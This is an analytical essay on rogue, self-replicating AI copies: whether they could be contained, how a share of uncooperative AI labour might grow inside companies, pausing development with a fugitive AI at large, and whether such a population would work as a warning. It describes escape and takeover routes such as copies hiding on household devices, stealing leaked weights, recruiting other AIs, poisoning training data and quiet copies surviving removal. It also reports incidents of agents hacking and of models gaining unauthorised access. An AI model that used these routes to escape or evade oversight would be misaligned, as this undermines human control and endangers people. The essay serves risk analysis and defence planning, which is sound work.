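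*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that natural selection can favour a mixture of AIs that benefit people and AIs that serve themselves, because benefiting people can hedge against risks that threaten many AIs at once. If people concentrated on removing harmful copies, the survivors could include many that did useful work and had human customers willing to defend them. Those survivors would be less dangerous in the short term but harder to get rid of.

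Incomplete removal could make the problem worse. One commenter on self-replicating agents compared it to stopping a course of antibiotics early, because the surviving copies would be the hardest to remove and would no longer have to compete with the others. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a family of malicious software. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again. Emotet had human operators, so its return is better evidence that people can rebuild a network than that software can evolve resistance.

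### What could raise the ceiling

**Better models.** A rogue population could become stronger without doing any research if somebody else's stronger model leaked. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional alternative to the AI 2027 scenario, describes about 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. They can't improve much because they lack the compute to train new models. Then the US government uses a leading company's model for autonomous hacking operations. The model rents computers from a cloud provider, where somebody copies the weights and sells access to them. Within a month, this model has replaced most of the weaker rogue AIs.

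No such wave of rogue AIs is known to have begun in 2026, but a leak could work this way. It would let the rogue population follow the frontier but not lead it, since the company would still have the original model, far more compute and probably a successor in training. Better models may also need more hardware, which would reduce the number of copies. The scenario's author thought the rogue population could never exceed a few million because the model in the story was too large.

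Suppose algorithms improve enough each year to triple the work a processor can do. After two years, the 20,000 processors in the earlier example would do the work that 180,000 did at the start. If everyone has the same algorithms, the rogue population would be no stronger relative to its opponents. But it would be more dangerous in absolute terms, and might learn to design a pathogen that it couldn't have designed two years earlier. A limit on its share of compute therefore gives some protection against takeover but much less against catastrophe.

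If rogue AIs made a breakthrough and kept it secret, only they would benefit. But AI companies have many more AIs and people working on such problems, so they are more likely to make the breakthrough first.

**Human allies.** People could help rogue AIs earn money and stay hidden, since they can pass identity checks, buy processors in shops and lease buildings. Many would do it for money. One participant in the 2024 exchange pointed out that an AI able to cover its own costs could also earn a profit for an owner. Businesses might therefore let such AIs multiply and adapt before any AI could do so alone. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline* scenario, 70% of the rogue AIs focus on making money, and most of these send some of it to the people who launched them. The scenario also includes a few million human activists who campaign for AI rights.

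A government that sheltered the copies could help them far more, but it would also control their electricity, so a different group of people might then be able to switch them off.

Recruiting other AI systems could suddenly raise the limit on how strong a rogue population could grow, because a recruited AI brings its own compute. A population with 0.1% of the world's compute could not plausibly rent a hundred times as much in a month, but it could gain that much by winning over the models running inside a company that had 10%.

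*What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares four fictional accounts of escaped AI, which differ mainly in how the AI gets around its shortage of compute. In one, an AI called U3 escapes unnoticed, but most of its further improvement happens inside the company that built it, where other copies are still working. In another, the escaped AI takes over a billion devices through a single software flaw. In a third, shortages of data and compute slow AI progress generally, and the escaped AIs remain a minor problem. These stories aren't evidence of how likely any of this is, but it is suggestive that in none of them does an escaped AI take over the world while still short of compute.

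Recruits inside a company would still run on machines the company could switch off if it noticed. The rogue copies outside would be helping with a takeover through an institution, which might be possible without them. AI systems can also help one another without planning to, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they left behind access material that others later used.

A rogue population of roughly human ability would therefore probably stay limited, and would grow weaker relative to AI companies for as long as those companies kept expanding. This is much less certain if the companies stop expanding while the rogue AIs can still obtain chips, or if AI inside the companies is misaligned too. The conclusion does not apply to a superintelligent rogue AI.

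### Uncooperative AI inside the companies

Misaligned AI inside a company runs on the company's computers, so it does not have to rent its own or hide from the police. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, modeled what might happen there in *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, published in August 2026 alongside a fuller technical account. The model covers AI development, not fugitive copies, so its results do not estimate how large a rogue population would become.

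The model divides this work into cooperative and uncooperative labour. Labour is uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and if it tends to make the next generation of AI uncooperative as well. Cooperative AI and human developers also produce some uncooperative AI by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Against this, people and cooperative AI build tools to detect and fix misbehaviour, while uncooperative AI works on evading them. In simplified form, the amount of new uncooperative labour is

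(1 − F) × (L + k × u)

where u is the current uncooperative share, L is leakage, k is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour, and F is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have both detected and fixed.

EleutherAI estimated that developers observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of AI work and miss as much again, so the uncooperative share of labour starts at 5%. It put leakage at about 6% of cooperative labour, assumed that both kinds of labour reproduce equally well, and calculated that F is now about 28%. With these numbers, once AI does nearly all the development work, about 8% of new labour would be uncooperative. Because that is more than the existing 5%, the share rises. More uncooperative AI then works on evasion, which lowers F. On the central estimate, the share settles at about 25%, above the 10% that EleutherAI treats, somewhat arbitrarily,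 as the start of high risk.

Small changes to the inputs lead to very different futures. Slightly more pessimistic assumptions end in a complete takeover of AI development by uncooperative labour. Any one of these changes would keep the share below 10%:

- leakage at about half the estimated rate;
- uncooperative labour reproducing less than 70% as well as cooperative labour;
- about three times as much effort on monitoring;
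- fixing known problems about six times as fast.

Developers can't fix what they haven't detected, so even extremely fast repairs would leave about 8% of the labour uncooperative. When EleutherAI ran the model many times with inputs drawn from its uncertainty ranges, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs.

The weakest assumption is that all the misbehaviour developers see today reproduces itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that most of it does not, but expects this to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. The 25% figure is therefore better read as the result of one set of plausible guesses than as a forecast.

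In the model, the uncooperative share grows smoothly, with no single moment at which people hand over control. AI's contribution to AI development overtakes the human contribution after about a year, but the uncooperative share does not change abruptly at that point. On the central path, it passes 10% about 1.4 years after the overtaking and 20% more than five years after it. The growth is smooth partly because EleutherAI held leakage and the other rates constant. A sudden jump in leakage, for example from a new AI model much less aligned than the last, would make control fail abruptly.

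A rogue population could affect this contest without growing. EleutherAI lists autonomous replication as one way for uncooperative behaviour to spread, alongside poisoned training data, and notes that it may be much easier to corrupt AI labour than to produce it. Companies collect training data from the internet, where a few thousand rogue copies could publish a great deal of text. If some of that text made the next generation of models less cooperative, the rogue copies would gain allies that the companies themselves run and pay for.

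## Whether uncontainable AI would close the warning window

Even a rogue population that never grew strong enough to rule could end humanity's chance to prevent catastrophe, if its survival made every useful response impossible. The argument that it would do so runs as follows:

1. Once a rogue population is uncontainable, nobody can remove it.
2. A population that nobody can remove will in time become able to disempower humanity, or AI that is able to will join it.
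3. No later response can prevent this.
4. Therefore the warning window closes on the day AI becomes uncontainable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

The first premise is true by definition, but only for a particular responder, deadline and burden of removal. That burden can fall, for example if an engineer finds a way to recognise the copies' network traffic. The argument holds only if nobody can ever remove the population, which is a much stronger claim.

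Responders might also not need to remove every copy if they could contain the remaining ones. In Gruetzemacher's example of how containment could fail, an AI splits its weights among many people's household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When governments start relaxing their emergency measures, the program restarts the AI, which has learned from its first failure. Governments could prevent this by keeping the measures in place indefinitely or by replacing the network and computing equipment, but he thinks they would do so only after damage that nearly ended civilisation.

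Under the second premise, disaster could happen in two ways. The rogue copies might grow strong enough to take over by themselves, which is unlikely for AIs of roughly human ability while AI companies keep expanding. Or a stronger AI might join them. A company would most likely be the one to build that AI, and if it were misaligned and able to take over, it would be dangerous even if no AI had escaped before. The rogue copies could help it from outside, but people could still prevent the catastrophe by not building the stronger AI.

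*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a similar danger in a world with no rogue population. It argues that even if developers learned to make AI that does what its owner intends, the number of AIs able to improve themselves would keep rising unless somebody prevented it. One commenter pointed out that preventing that increase for the foreseeable future might be much easier than taking control of the world forever. So people would have to deal with the threat of stronger AI anyway, and a rogue population would make it more urgent.

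### Three uses of a warning

The third premise depends on what people would use the warning window for. After a clear warning, they could try to remove the rogue AI, stop the development of stronger AI, or build defences. Uncontainability rules out removal, at least for the time being. But a government could still close the data centres where companies train their largest models, since the escaped copies are somewhere else, and a water company could still repair its software.

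A population of rogue AI copies could make it harder both to limit AI development and to repair defences. The copies could pay lobbyists to oppose limits on AI, or flood public debate with fake supporters. They could steal a model that a company had agreed not to release. A state caught running a secret training project in breach of a treaty could blame the rogue AI. Fear of the copies would also give every country a reason to want stronger AI. Defenders would be repairing their systems while the copies searched for flaws that had not yet been fixed.

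To see whether such damage closes the window, we can compare the chance of catastrophe with and without a response:

value of responding = P(catastrophe with no response) − P(catastrophe with the best available response)

Strictly speaking, the warning window closes only when catastrophe is certain whatever people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before an uncontainable AI escapes, the chance of catastrophe is 40% if people do nothing and 5% if they respond as well as they can. After it escapes, suppose the chances are 50% and 20%. Humanity's prospects are then much worse, because the best response leaves four times as much risk as before. But that response still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, compared with 35 before the escape.

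The argument for early closure assumes that people who lose their safety also lose all their influence. But an uncontainable AI could make people unsafe without taking away all their influence. To do that too, it would have to defeat attempts to stop stronger AI and build defences, as well as attempts to remove it.

### An exercise in which the players unplugged every server

A scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., seems to show a rogue AI closing the warning window. The players, who included well-known thinkers on AI and current or former government officials, started from the AI 2027 scenario. An AI went rogue so conspicuously that one player later described it as the biggest warning shot they could hope for. The players responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the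 end of the game, they largely agreed that they had lost. They expected the AI to expand its power somehow, whether by hacking, by manipulating people or by a method they would never think of.

The players did not play out the takeover. They judged that they would have been defeated because they assumed the AI in hiding was superintelligent. In the exercise, then, AI became uncontainable and capable of disempowering humanity at the same time. If the AI in hiding had been a 2026 model that funded itself through petty fraud, the same ending would have left the players with a policing problem.

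The outcome is disputed even for a superintelligence. In an online debate, one participant argued that such an AI could steal a lot of money within weeks, break into almost every computer, and then hire, trick or threaten people into releasing pandemics. The participant said it could rebuild afterwards using solar panels, salvaged chips and remote-controlled robots. A sceptic replied that chips and robots depend on an industrial economy that would collapse along with the people. The first participant then asked what would stop an AI as capable as John von Neumann if it had one chip, a solar panel, two robots and an empty planet. The sceptic conceded that it could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully. They still disagreed about how fast an AI could take over while people were alive and looking for it, which the players in Washington had to guess.

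The same player observed that the players had also switched off the AI systems that might have competed with the escaped AI. A few hundred hidden copies would be negligible beside the millions that a large company can run, but they would be the only AI in the world once every company had shut its systems down.

Speed mattered too. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when a highly capable AI has become independent but still relies on computers that people can identify, because it has not yet built up spare copies. The players took months, so they probably missed that period. If they had agreed on a shutdown plan in advance, they might have caught the AI in time.

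### Pausing with a fugitive at large

The exercise shows a dilemma for any government that knows a rogue AI has survived. If the government pauses AI development, the pause binds developers who obey the law, while the rogue AI can keep improving. If development continues, defenders keep better AI than the rogue one, but one of the new models might be more dangerous than the AI they were built to fight.

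How much a pause costs depends on how far behind the fugitive is and how fast it improves. Let L be the lead of the best company models, measured in months of progress at the normal rate, and let s be the fugitive's speed as a fraction of that rate. During a complete pause, the fugitive catches up after

L / s months

If the defenders' models were 24 months ahead, an escaped AI that improved as fast as the companies did before the pause would catch up in two years. At a quarter of that speed, it would take eight. It would then only match the paused models, and the defenders would have far more copies of those. The defenders have no lead over a superintelligence like the one in the exercise, so they could not count on having this time.

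A pause in AI development might also slow down the escaped AI. Rogue copies with little compute would improve most easily by stealing a better model, and companies would produce no better models during a pause. If development continues, each advance that strengthens the defenders may later strengthen the escaped AI too.

Much of the dilemma comes from treating a pause and a shutdown as the same thing. Governments could ban the training of stronger models while companies kept using their existing ones to find security flaws and search for rogue copies. The players in Washington gave up that help when they unplugged the servers. They may have had no choice if they suspected that the remaining AI was also misaligned, and a government with the same suspicion would face the full dilemma.

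AI companies already face a milder version of this problem, even without an escaped AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how, after the Hugging Face break-in, any company that slows down alone risks losing its place to the others. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI development might have to slow to give society "enough time" to harden itself against new capabilities. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing, but that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make such decisions under competitive pressure. An escaped AI would add a competitor that could not sign an agreement to slow down. If it were far behind, though, companies would have much less reason to fear it than to fear one another.

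The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement and disputes the underlying worry that self-improving AI would become autonomous and all-powerful. If it is right, companies would be less likely to create an uncontrollable AI by continuing development, and an escaped AI would be less likely to overtake them during a pause.

Developers could also slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on its risks could keep up. He did not want responsible developers to stop altogether, partly because that might leave AI to authoritarian powers. His second essay on the subject proposed five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They cover risk assessments,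 testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI developing better AI without needing people), and pacing the frontier itself.

The speed limit bears most directly on the dilemma because it would restrain the process most likely to produce an uncontrollable AI while still letting the defenders' models improve. None of the five principles depends on removing the rogue copies first. But a rogue AI would ignore a speed limit just as it would ignore a pause, so governments would need to restrict something it cannot do without.

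### Controlling compute

An escaped AI could ignore a law, but it would still need processors to train a large model. If governments controlled who could buy or rent processors in large quantities, a pause would bind the escaped AI as well as the companies. This seems the best way to ease the dilemma, though it would do more to limit the growth of the AI's copies than to eliminate them.

Gruetzemacher's measures for serious incidents include cutting off an AI's access to compute and breaking up or shutting down networks. He warns that such measures work only if the AI depends on equipment that authorities can reach. An AI that had spread to consumer devices might keep running on them, though slowly.

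A limit on processors would become less effective as algorithms improved. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes a million processors, that rogue copies can never obtain more than 1,000, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. The copies could train the model after a little over six years. If a pause slowed research so that the requirement only halved each year, they would need about ten. These numbers are invented, but at any steady rate of improvement, a fixed limit on processors would only delay the copies, not stop them permanently.

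The sceptic in the debate about superintelligence accepted that once superintelligent AI could run on personal computers, people would have lost all control of the situation, and whether they lived or died would depend on whether that AI was aligned. If so, the spread of efficient algorithms could close the warning window even if no AI had escaped.

### Defence by aligned AI

Some researchers think people could live safely alongside rogue AI as long as aligned AI controlled much more of the world's resources. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the best-known argument for this. The assumption is that whatever strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources and aligned AI could use an equivalent one to gain about as much.

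Suppose a rogue AI holds 1% of the world's resources and 99 groups of people hold 1% each. If each group can do as well as the AI, even by different means, each ends up with about as much influence as the AI, and humanity keeps about 99% of the total.

An uncontainable AI would be tolerable if defenders could match each new move it made. The warning window would stay open, and humanity would lose a small share of the future to the AI. But matching it requires aligned AI about as capable as the rogue AI, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

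A rogue AI might try to wipe out humanity, but people want to survive, so they have no use for an equivalent strategy. One commenter thought that with current technology a group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of destroying everyone else. That is hard to reconcile with RAND's finding that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about, but an attack that fell far short of extinction could still ruin the defenders. By one critic's account, Christiano hoped that at worst aligned AI could store people's minds on computers until the fighting was over, which few people would call a successful defence.

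**Threats favour whoever minds destruction less.** The proof behind the assumption applies to contests in which one side's loss is the other's gain. Another critic built a small game to show what can happen in other contests. Player A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If a player presses the button, there is a 60% chance that player wins and a 40% chance that both lose everything. If A passes, B has the same choices, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning. Each player values its own victory at 3 and mutual destruction at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0.

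B would press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can predict this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders, even though it has the same button as B and moves first.

People would give in like this only if they thought life under the rogue AI was more than 60% as good as victory, which seems unlikely. If they thought that life was worthless, they would press the button and accept a 40% chance of losing everything. Neither outcome resembles the even split that equal resources are supposed to produce.

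**Defenders have to obey the law.** *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a rogue AI can break into servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people, while people would be liable if a defensive AI did the same. An AI working for a security company could do little outside its clients' networks. One working for the police could act only after a crime, and only within its own country. One working for an army could act abroad, but might start a war. In return, lawful defenders get public trust, official cooperation and far more money and equipment. These benefits probably outweigh the legal limits against a small population of rogue AIs, which spends much of its effort on hiding.

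The same essay argues that if a rogue AI can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, the defenders' success in all the others is useless. It rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker at present. Imperfect defences can cover one another's gaps only if the attacker has to get through all of them, and a released pathogen doesn't have to get past banks' firewalls.

**An AI may go along with its owner's mistakes.** A critic of Christiano's essay argued that an AI that defers to its owner's short-term wishes would do worse than a misaligned AI that plans for the long term. Christiano answered that he meant wishes such as gaining influence and keeping control of it, which would let the AI compete on its owner's behalf. He worried that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If enough people did this, the 99% would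 shrink without any conflict.

These objections mainly show that the assumption isn't guaranteed to hold. A defender with a thousand times its opponent's resources can still win despite being slower, more law-abiding and more easily frightened, so a limited rogue population would probably lose most contests. Pandemics are the main exception. Better AI and more money might not save the defenders in time, so preparation matters more there than having the stronger AI.

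### Making society harder to take over

Preparation can start before anyone finds a rogue AI, and it is still useful if attempts to remove the AI fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience as societies' ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. One of its examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would obstruct a terrorist as well as a rogue AI. The report describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

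One of the two aims Gruetzemacher distinguishes is to keep recovery possible however capable the AI becomes, using physical and mathematical limits that it can't argue or hack its way around. For example, robot hardware could be built to stop working without regular cryptographic permission from a system that people control. Power stations could have physical off switches that no software can override, and require two people on site to restart. To be sure that recovery is always possible, planners would need a complete list of the ways it could become impossible, and Gruetzemacher concedes that nobody has one or is clearly able to manage the work.

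The other aim is to reduce the harm that emergency measures would do. Backup power and stocks of food and medicine would let a country survive a long network shutdown. This lowers C, the cost of stopping every copy. Suppose a week without networks would cost $30 billion, and a government is willing to bear $10 billion. If preparation cut the cost to $5 billion, the government would order the shutdown, and an AI that only such a shutdown could stop would no longer be uncontainable.

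He also expects a deterrent effect, since an AI considering a takeover would have more reason to believe that people would use drastic measures. This would deter only an AI that plans ahead and judges its own strength correctly.

OpenAI's 2026 proposals focus on computer security. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. It urges governments to give defenders advanced AI and to make companies secure their systems before strong hacking abilities become widely available. In September the company committed $1 billion to protecting essential services, starting in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI sells the kind of AI it wants defenders to use, but rogue AI could not later exploit the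 flaws they repair now, no matter whose model found them.

Defenders also have to notice an attack. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divide defence into delaying the spread of dangerous abilities, strengthening targets, detecting hostile agents and disrupting them. They would prioritise detection because the other work depends on it. One patch or known signature can stop an ordinary computer worm everywhere because the worm behaves the same way on every machine, but an AI agent can vary its methods between targets. It can also spread an operation across several companies' models so that no company sees the whole of it.

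Their proposals include decoy computers that attract hostile agents and an international exchange where AI and cloud companies would share warnings. They also want agents that deal with critical infrastructure to carry a verifiable identity. A rogue agent would be unlikely to register itself, but if every legitimate agent carried an identity, the rogue agent would have to steal or forge one.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) considers monitoring programs that would work like antivirus software for agents, and firewalls that would check what agents send and receive, and concludes that none of these tools is mature enough to use with confidence. Most of the proposals would take years to carry out, so they would help a great deal against rogue copies that stayed weak for a decade but very little against an AI that became able to take over within months.

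### When the window closes early

The arrival of uncontainable AI would close the warning window, or come very close to closing it, if any one of the following were true:

- the AI that escaped could already take over from wherever it was hiding;
- it could reach that level on so little compute that nobody could deny it the processors;
- companies and governments depended on AI so heavily that they could no longer stop developing it, even if they agreed that they should;
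- the copies and their allies had damaged public debate so badly that no such agreement was possible.

The warning window would stay open only if all four were false. People would also need enough time to use it, and enough trustworthy AI to keep the copies in check during that time.

The AI models of 2026 easily meet the first requirement, since none of them could take over the world from a hidden server. The second requirement gets harder to meet every year, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with each processor and publish many of these methods where a rogue AI could read them.

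## Whether a persistent rogue population would work as a warning

People might live alongside an uncontainable AI for years and still have time to prevent something worse, but only if they used that time. A rogue population that nobody can remove could seem an ideal reminder, because it would keep causing trouble. To reduce the risk from stronger AI, though, it would have to pass five tests:

1. People notice that something is happening.
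2. They attribute it to AI acting on its own.
3. They judge it grave enough to justify a costly response.
4. They draw the right lesson, which is that a stronger AI with similar faults could take over.
5. They act before the point of no return.

Failing any one test wastes the warning. The chance that a warning works is therefore the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that it has passed the earlier tests. With the invented figures of 80%, 80%, 50%, 50% and 60%, the result is

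0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.1

A single incident would have only about a 10% chance of working as a warning, even though its chance of passing each test is at least 50%.

A persistent population would cause many incidents. If each had an independent 10% chance of working as a warning, the chance that at least one of ten worked would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But incidents may fail for a shared reason. For example, officials who treat the first one as ordinary crime will probably treat the next nine the same way. People also get used to repeated incidents. If the first had a 10% chance of working and each ignored incident made the next a third less likely to work, even an endless series would have only about a 27% chance. Persistence helps a lot if later incidents give people new reasons to act, but much less if they repeat earlier ones.

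### How a limited rogue population would fare

Fraud victims and cloud companies would notice their losses, but each would see only a small part of what the copies were doing. Recent laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Copies that stole $100 million a year would fall well short of the $1 billion threshold. Other AI systems might not raise the alarm either. The newsletter Platformer reported that when investigators searched the records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they found only three to six cases of an agent briefly considering telling a human about the hacking.

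Attribution would be even harder. Hugging Face reported the July 2026 break-in to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI could make the connection from its own records because the agents were running on its machines. Nobody keeps such records for a copy on a rented server abroad. Investigators would have to show that no person was directing the copy, and any human helpers would have good reasons to lie.

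Criminals use AI too, so the methods of an attack would not show whether a rogue AI was behind it. A security executive described one criminal case to US senators (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). During an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system steered the attacker towards the network that controls the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. An attack by a rogue AI might have looked exactly the same to the utility.

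A limited population is also easy to tolerate, since by definition it cannot do the worst things. People would have to judge it by what it implied about stronger AI, and sceptics might not change their minds much. A study from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The strongest crux of their disagreement was whether an evaluation group would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. If a group found one, the sceptics' estimate of the chance of doom would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Even then, people who put the risk at 1% may not give up much to reduce it. A real rogue population would be stronger evidence than a test result, and might move them further.

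Even people who took the population seriously could draw the wrong lesson. They might conclude that computer security is poor, that fraudsters need longer sentences or that nobody should publish model weights. Acting on any of these conclusions could be useful, but it would not stop a company from training a much stronger misaligned AI on its own well-guarded machines.

Timing is the test a limited rogue population is most likely to pass, because such a population could appear well before any AI can take over. People might still spend much of the time in between arguing about who is behind the fraud.

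### Reasons to expect a good warning

Repeated harm would hold attention longer than a single incident, after which reporters move on and legislators lose interest. A rogue population that emptied bank accounts every week would give banks, insurers and victims a lasting reason to want action. Governments also find it easier to respond to past damage than to a forecast, so campaigners could point to last month's losses instead of asking ministers to imagine a future AI.

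Investigators could also study captured copies of a rogue AI. METR has asked AI companies to give outside experts broad access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If police seized a server with a rogue copy on it, researchers could run the copy in isolation without asking a company for access, repeat their tests and compare it with copies from elsewhere. They would still lack the training data, though, and the copy might behave differently if it could tell that it was in a laboratory.

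Another argument is that flawed AI would act too early. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named this idea after a video game player who charges into battle while his team is still planning. Suppose many AIs secretly want to take over. Each has to estimate how long it needs to prepare, and each has a reason not to wait forever, since people might discover it or a rival AI might strike first. The most overconfident AI will attack first and probably fail, and everybody will then know that such AIs exist.

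In titotal's simplest simulation, 1,000 AIs each need ten years to prepare. Their estimates are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of two years. The date of the first attack depends on the lowest estimate, which on average is

10 − 2k years

where k is the number of standard deviations by which the lowest of n estimates typically falls below the mean.

| Number of AIs | k | Average date of the first attack |
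|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | Year 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | Year 6.9 |
| 3 | 0.85 | Year 8.3 |

The simulations gave similar results. The first attack most often came after about 3.8 years with 1,000 AIs and 7.5 years with ten. In another version, developers released better AIs over five years. Over that time, the preparation an AI needed fell from ten years to one, and AIs estimated it more accurately. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, from an AI that struck 7.6 years too soon. To make the first attacker succeed, titotal had to assume that the earliest AIs needed a century to prepare. Even their overconfident estimates were then so long that more capable AIs arrived and attacked first.

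As titotal stressed, these are toy models. Their weakest assumption is that each AI makes mistakes independently, since copies of one model would probably make similar mistakes. If 90% of the variance in the estimates came from errors that all 1,000 AIs shared, the first attack would come on average in about year 8 instead of year 3.5. A thousand copies would then give little more warning than three or four unrelated AIs. The argument would also fail if AI progressed very fast, a possibility titotal acknowledged but thought extremely unlikely.

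A limited rogue population could add to the number of overconfident attackers, especially if its copies had diverged since escaping. But many of them might not want to take over, and an AI that only wants to keep running has no reason to attack a government. These AIs would make smaller mistakes, such as stealing from a victim who then calls the police.

### Why the survivors might be quiet

The same process that exposes reckless copies also removes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population has 900 loud copies and 100 quiet ones, and nobody starts new copies. Each week, people find and remove half the loud copies and 5% of the quiet ones. A loud copy causes one reported incident a week, and a quiet copy causes one every 20 weeks.

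| | Start | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Loud copies | 900 | About 4 |
| Quiet copies | 100 | About 66 |
| Reported incidents per week | 905 | About 7 |

The population has fallen by 93%, but incidents have fallen by more than 99%. An official who counted only reports would think the problem was almost gone, even though two thirds of the quiet copies were still running. The clean-up would have left the copies that were hardest to find, which would also be the least useful as a warning.

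Selection for quiet copies has limits. Quiet copies still need money and processors, so investigators who inspected random samples of rented servers might find them even if no victim complained. A change that made a copy quieter might also make it earn less. Still, the better people are at removing copies that cause trouble, the less trouble they should expect from those that remain, so a decade without incidents would be weak evidence that the population had died out.

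Loud copies would not necessarily alarm people either. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. Earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid were more sophisticated and did cut off electricity, but only for hours, and few people outside the security profession remember them. It would be technically astonishing for an AI to survive worldwide removal efforts, but if it only committed card fraud, the public might care less about it than about a week without petrol.

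Staff at AI companies had become somewhat used to escapes before July 2026. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the Hugging Face incident felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers.

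In titotal's story illustrating the principle, people at first dismiss escaped AIs as bad malware. The attacks then become more serious, and after several thousand deaths the major military powers ban nearly all AI development. In titotal's view, a series of gradually stronger attacks would alert people to the danger. Others expect people to become complacent, since no single attack would be much worse than the one before.

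### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone, take this second view. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they point out that people once expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs then did both in laboratory tests, and the world showed little concern. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so its misbehaviour can always look minor. The next escape attempt will be a little more competent, but by then people will be used to hearing about such attempts.

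They argue that a superintelligence would give no warning shots, because it would not make clumsy mistakes that left people time to stop it. Any warning would therefore have to come from a much weaker AI, and people could easily blame something specific to that AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the danger was bad people and that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, they might say that the AI had been too stupid to notice and that a smarter AI would solve the problem.

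Companies could respond to a limited rogue population in the same way, by saying that it escaped because an old model was badly trained, that the new models are better behaved, and that people need them to hunt the old ones. Each claim might be true, but together they would not show that the new models were safe enough to be given more power.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI developers could learn much from a failure. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe and changed the design. AI developers cannot yet trace misbehaviour to its cause, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. On this view, captured copies might give researchers thousands of examples of rogue behaviour without giving them a reliable way to build an AI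 that avoids it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, biosafety experts were already worried about lab leaks, and especially about gain-of-function research that makes viruses deadlier or more infectious. Even a small chance that a leak had started the pandemic seems a good enough reason to ban the riskiest experiments. Few scientists do this work, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider its benefits negligible, so a ban would have done little harm. By August 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding such research, but there was little or no international coordination, and the subject had become more politically divisive.

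The comparison with COVID-19 shows that the size of a disaster does not determine the lesson people draw from it. The pandemic was noticed and judged grave about as clearly as any event could be, but people did not agree on its cause, and so did not agree on the lesson. A rogue population might do better as a warning, since captured copies would be physical evidence and new ones would keep appearing. But banning a few virus experiments costs much less than stopping an industry on which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars. If governments would not ban the experiments, getting them to stop AI development looks harder.

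Shocks sometimes lead to sweeping action, even against the wrong target. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them. Some officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had that plan ready. Preparation therefore matters more than the form of the warning.

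### Three yardsticks for a warning

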